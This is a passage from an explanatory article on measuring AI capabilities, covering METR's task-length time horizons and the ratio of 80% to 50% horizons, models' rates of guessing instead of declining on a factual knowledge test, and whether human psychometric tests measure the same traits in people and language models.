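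The ADeLe curves are not well suited to comparing slopes. A question that needs little logic may need a lot of chemistry knowledge, and failures caused by the chemistry make the logic curve look shallower. Choosing suitable questions for each demand reduces the problem but leaves fewer questions. The curves for understanding other minds use 343 questions, with only 13 at one level.

A larger volume of work lowers the chance of completing a task without error, even when the work requires no more skill. A model that gets each easy sum right 98% of the time will get ten such sums all correct only 82% of the time. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a distortion that makes abilities look lower than they are, but for someone who needs all ten sums to be right, the 82% directly measures reliability. METR based its best-known measure on a similar idea, using a scale that makes slopes easier to compare.

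### Task length and time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its suite has 228 tasks, from one-second questions to projects of up to 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times contractors on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks lacked valid times and were given a time set by an expert instead.

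Each AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β is the slope. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to an agent working alone for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than humans.

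#### A constant failure rate

The simplest theory of why long tasks are harder is that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If λ is that failure rate, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

p = e^(−λt)

Setting p to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of −ln 0.5 / λ, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of −ln 0.8 / λ. The failure rate cancels when one is divided by the other:

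80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes.

If the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon were the same for every model, at 0.32 or any other value, the 50% horizon would determine the 80% horizon, and one dimension would be enough. In METR's formula the ratio depends only on the slope, so models have the same ratio exactly when they have the same slope. If the ratio varied, some models would be more reliable than others with the same 50% horizon.

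#### Measured ratios

The figures for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread that reports METR's results, and from a later comment there. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that of Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% figures for both models come from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) and a reply by one of METR's researchers. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from adjusted values that METR published.

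| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | About 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 20 min | 20 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 h | 42 min | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

All six ratios are below 0.32, and they fall as the models get better. If we take these ratios at face value, reliability has lagged behind capability. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4's, but its 80% horizon is only three and a half times as long.

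The trend is much less certain than it looks in the table. The figures come from two versions of the task suite, and from both before and after a March 2026 fix to an error that had made all the curves too shallow. The larger problem is that Claude Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the suite could measure. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its 50% horizon. Given that interval, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.22 even if the model's 80% horizon were known exactly.

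The ratio also varies widely under reasonable changes to the analysis. The values below come from METR, and some were calculated backward from its adjusted figures.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 51 min | 0.12 |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
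| One slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min | About 1 h 36 min | 0.19 |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | Just over 2 h | About 0.22 |

The last row shows the effect of failures on easy tasks. The curve in METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. That lowers the 80% horizon but, surprisingly, raises the 50% horizon, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the curve low at long task lengths. These failures matter because failing at easy work is what people mean by unreliability. But broken tasks and software faults can look the same, and a handful of them can change the result.

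Errors in task lengths could produce the downward trend without any change in reliability. A single person's time on a task is often off by a factor of two or three, and the longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long. These errors inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models and lower the 80% horizons of nearly all models. Correcting for them brings Claude Opus 4.6 close to GPT-5's uncorrected 0.18, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

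#### One slope or many

A more direct test is whether separate slopes for each model improve predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. METR found that they make predictions worse, and that the curve with a single slope for all models predicted best of those it tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11 of them.

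This favors one dimension, but the test could easily miss a modest second one. Each model's slope is hard to estimate from 228 tasks, and a noisy estimate can predict worse than a common average even when the true slopes differ. The long-run trend also fits a shared slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons and grew at a similar rate. A speaker in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, called the matching growth rates a puzzle. A shared slope would explain them, because it keeps the ratio between the two horizons constant.

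A varying ratio wouldn't prove that there are two dimensions either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon across that whole range, while the same gain elsewhere moves it much less. The first four models in the table have 80% horizons inside this range and 50% horizons above it. Their ratios could differ from those of stronger models even if all models had the same slope on a proper scale of difficulty.

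The 80% horizon also depends on how the analyst treats differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones raise it. One of METR's statisticians agreed that the random-task version was the right one to use, but obtained 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. Until analysts agree more closely, a ratio based on the 80% horizon is weak evidence.

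#### Unlucky runs or impossible tasks

Even a well-measured ratio would mix inconsistency with uneven ability, as the generality measure does. METR's figures for GPT-5 help separate the two. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third averaged 50%, differences between tasks accounted for at least two-thirds of the variance in its results, and variation between runs of the same task accounted for at most a third.

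Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Differences between tasks can also explain why the ratios are below 0.32. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution (a common model for positive quantities), the ratio depends on how widely the rates vary.

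| Standard deviation of failure rates, relative to their mean | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.10 |

We would therefore expect a low ratio from an agent that handles some long tasks easily and others hardly at all. That unevenness reflects limited breadth, or recorded task lengths that are a poor guide to difficulty. It doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is erratic.

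Newer models have made all of this harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues note in the full title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't report 99% horizons, which would need many more very short tasks and would be even more sensitive to faulty ones.

### Willingness to guess

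Leading models differ much more in their willingness to guess. Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose leaderboard Zhu analyzed, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues used essentially the same ratio in 2024 and found that it rose with model size.

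These are the company's results from October and November 2026. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate | Place on the company's overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | Second in mid-November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | Behind Gemini 4 Carbon in late October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | First in late October |
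| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% | Nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both ranked at or near the top within three weeks of each other, yet one guessed more than five times as often as the other. Overall capability therefore doesn't determine willingness to guess. The different effort settings may account for some of the gap, since longer reasoning may make a model either more or less likely to answer. Four models are also too few for a meaningful correlation.

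How many wrong answers a user should expect depends on the model's accuracy as well as its guessing rate. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions. One that gets 40% right and guesses on 11% of the rest gives wrong answers to 6.6%.

The guessing rate can even rise because a model has improved. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 20 wrong, for a guessing rate of 40%. Its developer then trains it to answer correctly 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gets the same 20 wrong but now declines only 10, so its guessing rate is 67%. This could explain part of the rise that Zhou and colleagues observed, but not all of it, because in models without instruction tuning the share of wrong answers itself went up.

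#### Ability or trained policy

A model can decline many questions without any ability, but declining the right ones requires some ability to tell which ones it would get wrong. The hypothetical model below would get 60 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Decline half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
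| Decline when unsure, with good self-knowledge | 56 | 4 | 40 | 9% |

Random refusal cuts the guessing rate from 100% to 29% without any self-knowledge, but it also removes half the correct answers. A low guessing rate is therefore good evidence of self-knowledge only if the model loses few correct answers in reaching it. The fairest comparison would be to run each model at the same effort, vary the penalty for wrong answers, and plot how many correct answers the model loses for each error it avoids.

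The 2026 figures seem to reflect how each developer trained its models to balance answering against declining, more than how capable the models are. The figures for the two Google models are close together and far below those for the other two, and the more capable Google model guessed more than the less capable one.

The 2024 study comes closer to an experiment because it included nine pairs of models that shared the same initial training, with only one model in each pair given instruction tuning. The tuned models avoided questions far less often and gave many more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that such tuning has usually penalized answers that hedge or sound uncertain. Developers can therefore change how often a model guesses even after it has acquired most of its knowledge. It is harder to tell from these pairs whether they can make it guess less without losing correct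 answers, because the tuning also raised accuracy and much of the untuned models' avoidance was only unusable text.

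## Whether tests measure the same thing in people and models

Many of the measures described so far use people as the yardstick. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and Zhou and colleagues based their 2024 difficulty scale on people's estimates of how often the average person would fail. Developers also publish their models' results on law exams and university entrance tests alongside human candidates' results.

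Someone who only wants to know whether a model can pass a law exam can take its score at face value. It is a bigger step to say that the model has the ability the exam measures in people, because the exam must then relate to that ability in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

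F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

Here F is the distribution of scores x among test-takers with ability θ, and g is the group they belong to. If the equation holds, knowing whether a test-taker is a person or a model doesn't help us predict their score once we know their ability.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test for invariance in steps, using the factor model from earlier with one extra term:

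x = τ + λθ + ε

As before, θ is ability, λ is the test's loading and ε is the remainder. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score of a test-taker with θ = 0. Earlier formulas don't include it because standardizing the scores makes it zero. For comparisons with people, it is convenient to set θ = 0 at the human average and measure ability in human standard deviations.

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What analysts can then compare |
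|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests load on which factors | Whether abilities group in the same way |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | How ability varies and how it relates to other measures |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | Average ability |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Raw scores, including how widely they vary |

Unequal intercepts create false differences in ability. Suppose each standard deviation of reasoning ability adds 10 points to a test score (the loading), and a person of average ability scores 50 (the intercept for people). A model has the same ability as the average person, but its training text contained many similar questions, which adds 12 points to its score, so its intercept and its score are both 62. An analyst who uses the human intercept will calculate an ability of (62 − 50)/10, or 1.2 standard deviations above average, which would wrongly put the model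 ahead of 88% of people.

If only one test in a set has this bonus, the analyst can spot it, because the model will score 62 on that test and 50 on the others. But if every test has a loading of 10 and the same bonus, the scores will be the same as those of a model whose ability really is 1.2, so the analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

When a test's loading differs between people and models, the same score gap within each group reflects a different gap in ability. If the loading is 10 for people and 20 for models, a 10-point gap corresponds to one standard deviation of ability between two people but half of one between two models.

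The strict level involves reliability, because ε includes variation from run to run. An erratic model and a steady person could have the same ability and the same expected score, and comparing their average scores would still be fair. But the model would score far above or below its expected score more often, so the two would have different chances of reaching a given pass mark.

### Personality questionnaires

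The most thorough tests of invariance between people and language models come from personality research. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with two questionnaires designed to measure five broad traits, such as extraversion.

The first had 50 statements, which respondents rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements are opposites, so a person who agrees with "I am extraverted" will usually disagree with "I am introverted". To put both kinds on one scale, the researchers replaced each answer s to a reversed statement with 6 − s. They defined agree bias as the average score on ordinary statements minus the average on reversed statements. A respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 5 on the ordinary statements and 1 on the reversed ones, for an agree bias of 4.

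The average agree bias was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the questionnaire online. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people but not clearly outside the human range. The other two models had a bias of 1.5, which was clearly outside it.

Average trait scores can hide this problem. If half the statements are reversed, a respondent who agrees with everything averages 3, the middle of the scale. People's averages are also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite in their position paper. A model that ignores what the statements mean can therefore appear to have an ordinary human personality.

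The second experiment tested the configural level, the first level of invariance. Each model completed a 60-question inventory 100 times in each of several setups. In most setups, the researchers gave the model a different persona each time, such as someone who loves to hike. In people, each question loads mainly on the trait it is supposed to measure. None of the models showed this pattern in any setup, so the questionnaire failed at this level. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that in these results the human factor model fitted very badly even where the usual estimate of score reliability looked good.

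Later studies mostly agree. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two established questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in people and models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also criticize testing language models with five-trait questionnaires. They note that people increasingly use such questionnaires to compare systems and support claims about governance.

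*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models on four workplace questionnaires, found more mixed results. The work performance questionnaire kept its factor structure. On the work engagement questionnaire, the similarity between the models' loadings and people's averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, but chance alone would give about 0.76 for a questionnaire of that shape, and ten of the 37 models did not clearly beat chance. On all four questionnaires, the models' answers blurred distinctions that people make, with the general factor accounting for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variance in models than in people.

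These failures don't show that ability tests will fail too. A personality questionnaire relies on self-description, and some of its statements make little sense for a program. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gives the example "I like to go to parties". An algebra problem has the same right answer whoever solves it, and a habit of agreeing won't produce that answer. The variation in the 2023 study also came mostly from personas the researchers assigned, while ability studies use models that differ in what they can do. But the personality research does show that scores can look normal even when a test doesn't have the structure it has in people, and this could happen with ability tests too.

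### Human ability categories applied to models

Both people and models show a general factor in ability tests, and it is usually stronger in models. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai (2024) to treat this pattern of positive correlations, rather than human-level performance, as the mark of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A general factor in both groups is only weak evidence of invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same thing in both. The factor could have a different cause in each group, and the tests' loadings and intercepts could differ between groups.

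The four-ability model that failed in Ilić and Gignac's leaderboard study was a stricter check because it came from a classification of human abilities. Its failure is only weak evidence against configural invariance, because the 12 tests were so similar that they might not have separated four abilities in people either.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same classification of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). In their definition, AGI is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. They measure progress toward it by testing ten broad areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage, each worth 10% of the total.

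This definition requires little invariance when used as a checklist. A model that can't store new memories lacks something every healthy adult has, regardless of the factor structure of its scores. Invariance matters more when a few tests represent a whole area. This works in people because those who do well on one mathematics test tend to do well on others, and psychologists used such correlations to identify the areas. If models' skills group differently, a high score on the chosen tests is weaker evidence of ability in the rest of the area.

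Comparing a model's level in an area with an adult's also requires equal intercepts. A model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles may score as well as an adult on a test of reasoning about new problems, yet be worse at handling a problem that is really new.

### Questions that favor one group

A question shows differential item functioning when people and models of the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for models, and a discrimination of 1 for both. At an ability of 0.5, the formula from item response theory gives a person a 62% chance of success and a model a 38% chance. People have the advantage at every level of ability, which psychologists call uniform differential functioning. If the discriminations differ, the gap changes with ability and may reverse. In the factor model, differences in difficulty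 correspond to unequal intercepts and differences in discrimination to unequal loadings.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports an extreme example from a 21-question physics test. The researchers gave three models screenshots of the English version, 30 times for each question. On one question that 87% of first-year physics students had answered correctly, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer 97% of the time. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the translation, so the failure is poor evidence about the model's grasp of physics.

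Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, searched systematically for questions on which people and chatbots perform differently. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

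The researchers matched test-takers on their rest score, which is the number of other questions they got right. They used logistic regression to predict success on each question, first from the rest score alone and then with the group added. A third model also let the effect of the rest score differ between groups. They flagged a question if the group made a statistically significant difference and improved the fit by at least a set amount.

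This method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions, four favoring the chatbots and six favoring the students. It also flagged ten of the 40 entrance exam questions, six favoring the chatbots and four favoring people. A simpler method, which compares the two groups' odds of answering a question correctly among test-takers with similar scores on the other questions, flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions.

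| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

The two groups have similar averages because their strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out. The correlation between students' and chatbots' success rates across the 22 questions is −0.07, so questions that were hard for students were no more likely to be hard for chatbots. The small number of questions makes the 95% interval wide, from −0.48 to 0.36, but it still excludes a strong positive correlation.

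The individual flags are less certain because the 20 runs of each chatbot tend to repeat the same mistakes. If two runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.75 on a question, the 120 runs provide about as much information as eight independent test-takers (120 / (1 + 19 × 0.75)), but the significance tests treat them as 120. The researchers checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students, but students are independent of one another, so this check doesn't reproduce the problem.

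Some gaps may also have little to do with chemistry. Both tests included images and formulas, which the chatbots had to read from a PDF. A chatbot that misreads a diagram will get the question wrong even if it can do the chemistry.

Matching on the rest score can only reveal that a question is unusual compared with the others. If training on similar material made every question easier for chatbots to the same degree, their rest scores would rise too, and no question would stand out.

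Differential functioning also occurs when only models take the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard the same questions are for models in English and other languages. On grade-school math problems in ten languages, an average of 48% of questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU, the figure was 32%, and it reached 69% in Swahili. The average shift in difficulty was enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. A test that works the same way for people and models in English might therefore not do so in Swahili.

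### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If a test had scalar invariance, each question would be equally difficult for people and models of the same ability. Difficulty estimates from the two groups would then have a correlation close to 1, apart from measurement error. Several studies have compared these estimates on a larger scale than the chemistry test.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 open models on 549 questions from a national assessment of US school students and 504 reading questions for learners of English. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to the right answer with the share of students who had chosen it. The highest correlations, from 0.32 to 0.56, were on the intermediate questions for English learners. Correlations were mostly weaker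 in history and economics. On some history questions for ten-year-olds, some models gave the right answer a significantly higher probability when fewer students had chosen it. Larger models did not match the students' order of difficulty any better than small ones.

These comparisons set one model's confidence against the average of many students. A single student's answers would also correlate imperfectly with that average, because every student has particular gaps. A fairer comparison would average over many models to remove the quirks of each.

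*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used item response theory to estimate how hard each question in six benchmarks was for models in general, based on results from more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. When newer models whose results were not used in the estimates were tested, their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest. So largely the same questions are hard for different models.

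Kordi and colleagues found little relation between how difficult questions are for models and human measures of difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in competition math problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 in one set of math problems and at −0.08 in another. But the measures were school grades, expert ratings, and features such as length, not results from people answering the questions, so they may be poor guides to what people find difficult. The study is therefore better evidence that questions rank similarly in difficulty across models than that they rank differently for people.

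In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked over 20 models to predict how hard test questions would be for students, after showing the models the right answers. They compared the predictions with difficulty values from real students. For the 667 medical licensing questions, each value came from more than 300 students. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT math. GPT-5, at 0.34, did worse than the older GPT-4.1, at 0.44. In a later study of a reading and writing test, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

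A poor prediction of difficulty is not by itself evidence for or against invariance. Expert mathematicians may misjudge what children find hard, even if a mathematics test measures the same thing in both groups. More relevantly, Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions and estimated difficulty from their success rates. These estimates agreed with the difficulty for students even less than the models' predictions did.

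Part of that disagreement comes from questions that are too easy for models. If nearly every model answers two questions correctly, their success rates can't show which is slightly harder. This lowers the correlation even if the true order of difficulty is the same for students and models. Measurement error also lowers it, especially with only about 20 models, but the error would have to be severe to hide close agreement. If the observed correlation were 0.25, and the difficulty values had score reliabilities of 0.95 for students and 0.50 for models, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise it only to 0.36.

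Models and people may agree on which questions are harder but disagree on how hard they are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) treats the two kinds of agreement as separate requirements for trying out new tests on models instead of students. In one case it reviews, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90, though the questions' true difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. In another, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil.

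A similar split appears when models act as judges. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares a hate speech scale based on people's ratings with one based on models' ratings. The two scales ranked comments in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. But the models had a much higher threshold for the most severe items, such as whether a comment calls for genocide. So an analyst could use either scale to rank comments, but could not apply a cutoff from one to the other.

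#### One scale for people and models

Another approach is to fit a single statistical model to both groups, as Gor and colleagues did in *Do Great Minds Think Alike?* (2024). They used over 300,000 quiz answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems to rate each person and system on several dimensions of skill. People did better on questions that required finding what a set of indirect clues had in common, while the leading language models of the time did better on requests for a specific fact.

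A joint scale like this assumes invariance instead of testing it, because it gives each question the same properties for everyone. Any difference between the groups must then appear as a difference in ability on one of the dimensions. Describing differences this way can be more useful than a long list of flagged questions. For example, if chatbots fail at chemistry questions with diagrams, an analyst can either report differential functioning on each question or add a second ability, reading diagrams, on which chatbots are weaker. Adding the second ability makes the comparison fair again, but one score can then no longer rank people and chatbots in chemistry.

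### The case for and against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. Test designers choose and score questions using data from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to that group. The trait a test measures may not carry over to models either, because psychologists derived it from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives. The paper compares the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

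The comparison with a robot arm works better for extraversion than for arithmetic. A robot arm has no heart, but language models do solve arithmetic problems, and the dispute is about what that performance implies for other tasks. The paper is more convincing in its narrower claim that, without a test of invariance, a model's score on a human test doesn't mean what the same score would mean for a person. The evidence on question difficulty supports this by showing that the same total can come from very different sets of right answers.

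Tests designed for AI would not avoid the problem, as the paper acknowledges, because they also have to work the same way for different models. MMLU, for instance, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a simple average across questions counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general ability.

Gignac and Ilić argue the opposite in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025). AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer in one sitting, while human intelligence tests usually have 15 to 60. Using results from 591 models, they cut three benchmarks to about 60 questions each. Scores on the short versions correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full ones. People could also take the short versions, which would allow direct comparisons with models.

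Short tests make it easier to give people and models the same questions, which researchers must do before they can check for invariance, but they don't establish invariance. Gignac and Ilić chose the questions using only models' answers, and a question that separates strong models from weak ones may not do the same for people. One of the benchmarks involves completing everyday sentences, which most adults should find easy. If nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, there is too little variation to estimate loadings for people.

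### Whether models form a population

A test of invariance compares two groups, and it isn't obvious what the group of models should be. Sühr and colleagues raised this problem in their 2023 study of personality. GPT-4 could be one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each run draws a different individual.

Repeated runs of one model are the easiest data to collect, but they differ because the model is inconsistent. A factor analysis of them would therefore show which errors tend to occur together, not which abilities do. The runs may also vary too little to analyze. Without personas or a preset first answer, the models in the 2023 study gave such similar answers, even at higher temperatures, that the researchers couldn't run a factor analysis. Personas add variation, but it reflects how well a model plays different characters.

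Using many different models is closer to what psychologists do with people. But a leaderboard contains whatever its users submitted, including many near-copies, so it is not a sample from any defined population. Kearns warns that standard statistical inference may not apply to language models as it does to people.

Meredith's definition concerns test-takers at a given level of ability, so it doesn't require the models to be a representative sample or to have the same range of ability as people. It does require a test to work in the same way for all the models in the group, which may not be true of groups that mix old and new systems. In the chemistry study, the chatbots' total scores formed two separate clusters, one for each generation.

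The number of models also limits which differences a significance test can detect. Suppose two ability tests correlate at 0.50 among 1,000 people. The table shows which correlations among models would not differ significantly from that.

| Independent models | Correlations not significantly different from 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| 591 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

The study of Humanity's Last Exam included 29 models. With a sample that small, the two tests could be almost unrelated or very closely related in models without showing a significant difference from people. A simulation by Sharma and colleagues found that a sample of this size could detect clearly distinct abilities in different subjects, but not small differences between them.

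Small samples make invariance look more likely than it is. The analyst assumes that the loadings and intercepts are equal for people and models, and rejects this only if the data contradict it strongly enough, which data from a few models rarely can. A study of 20 chatbots that found no significant difference from people would therefore be weak evidence that the test works the same way for both.

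Hardy and colleagues used a larger sample of more than 4,000 leaderboard entries, which would be plenty for a formal comparison with people even if only a few hundred were independent. Researchers would then need several hundred people to answer the same questions. But samples that large consist of openly available models, many of them small or old. There are only a few dozen leading models, and a test that works the same way for people and open models might still work differently for the leading ones.
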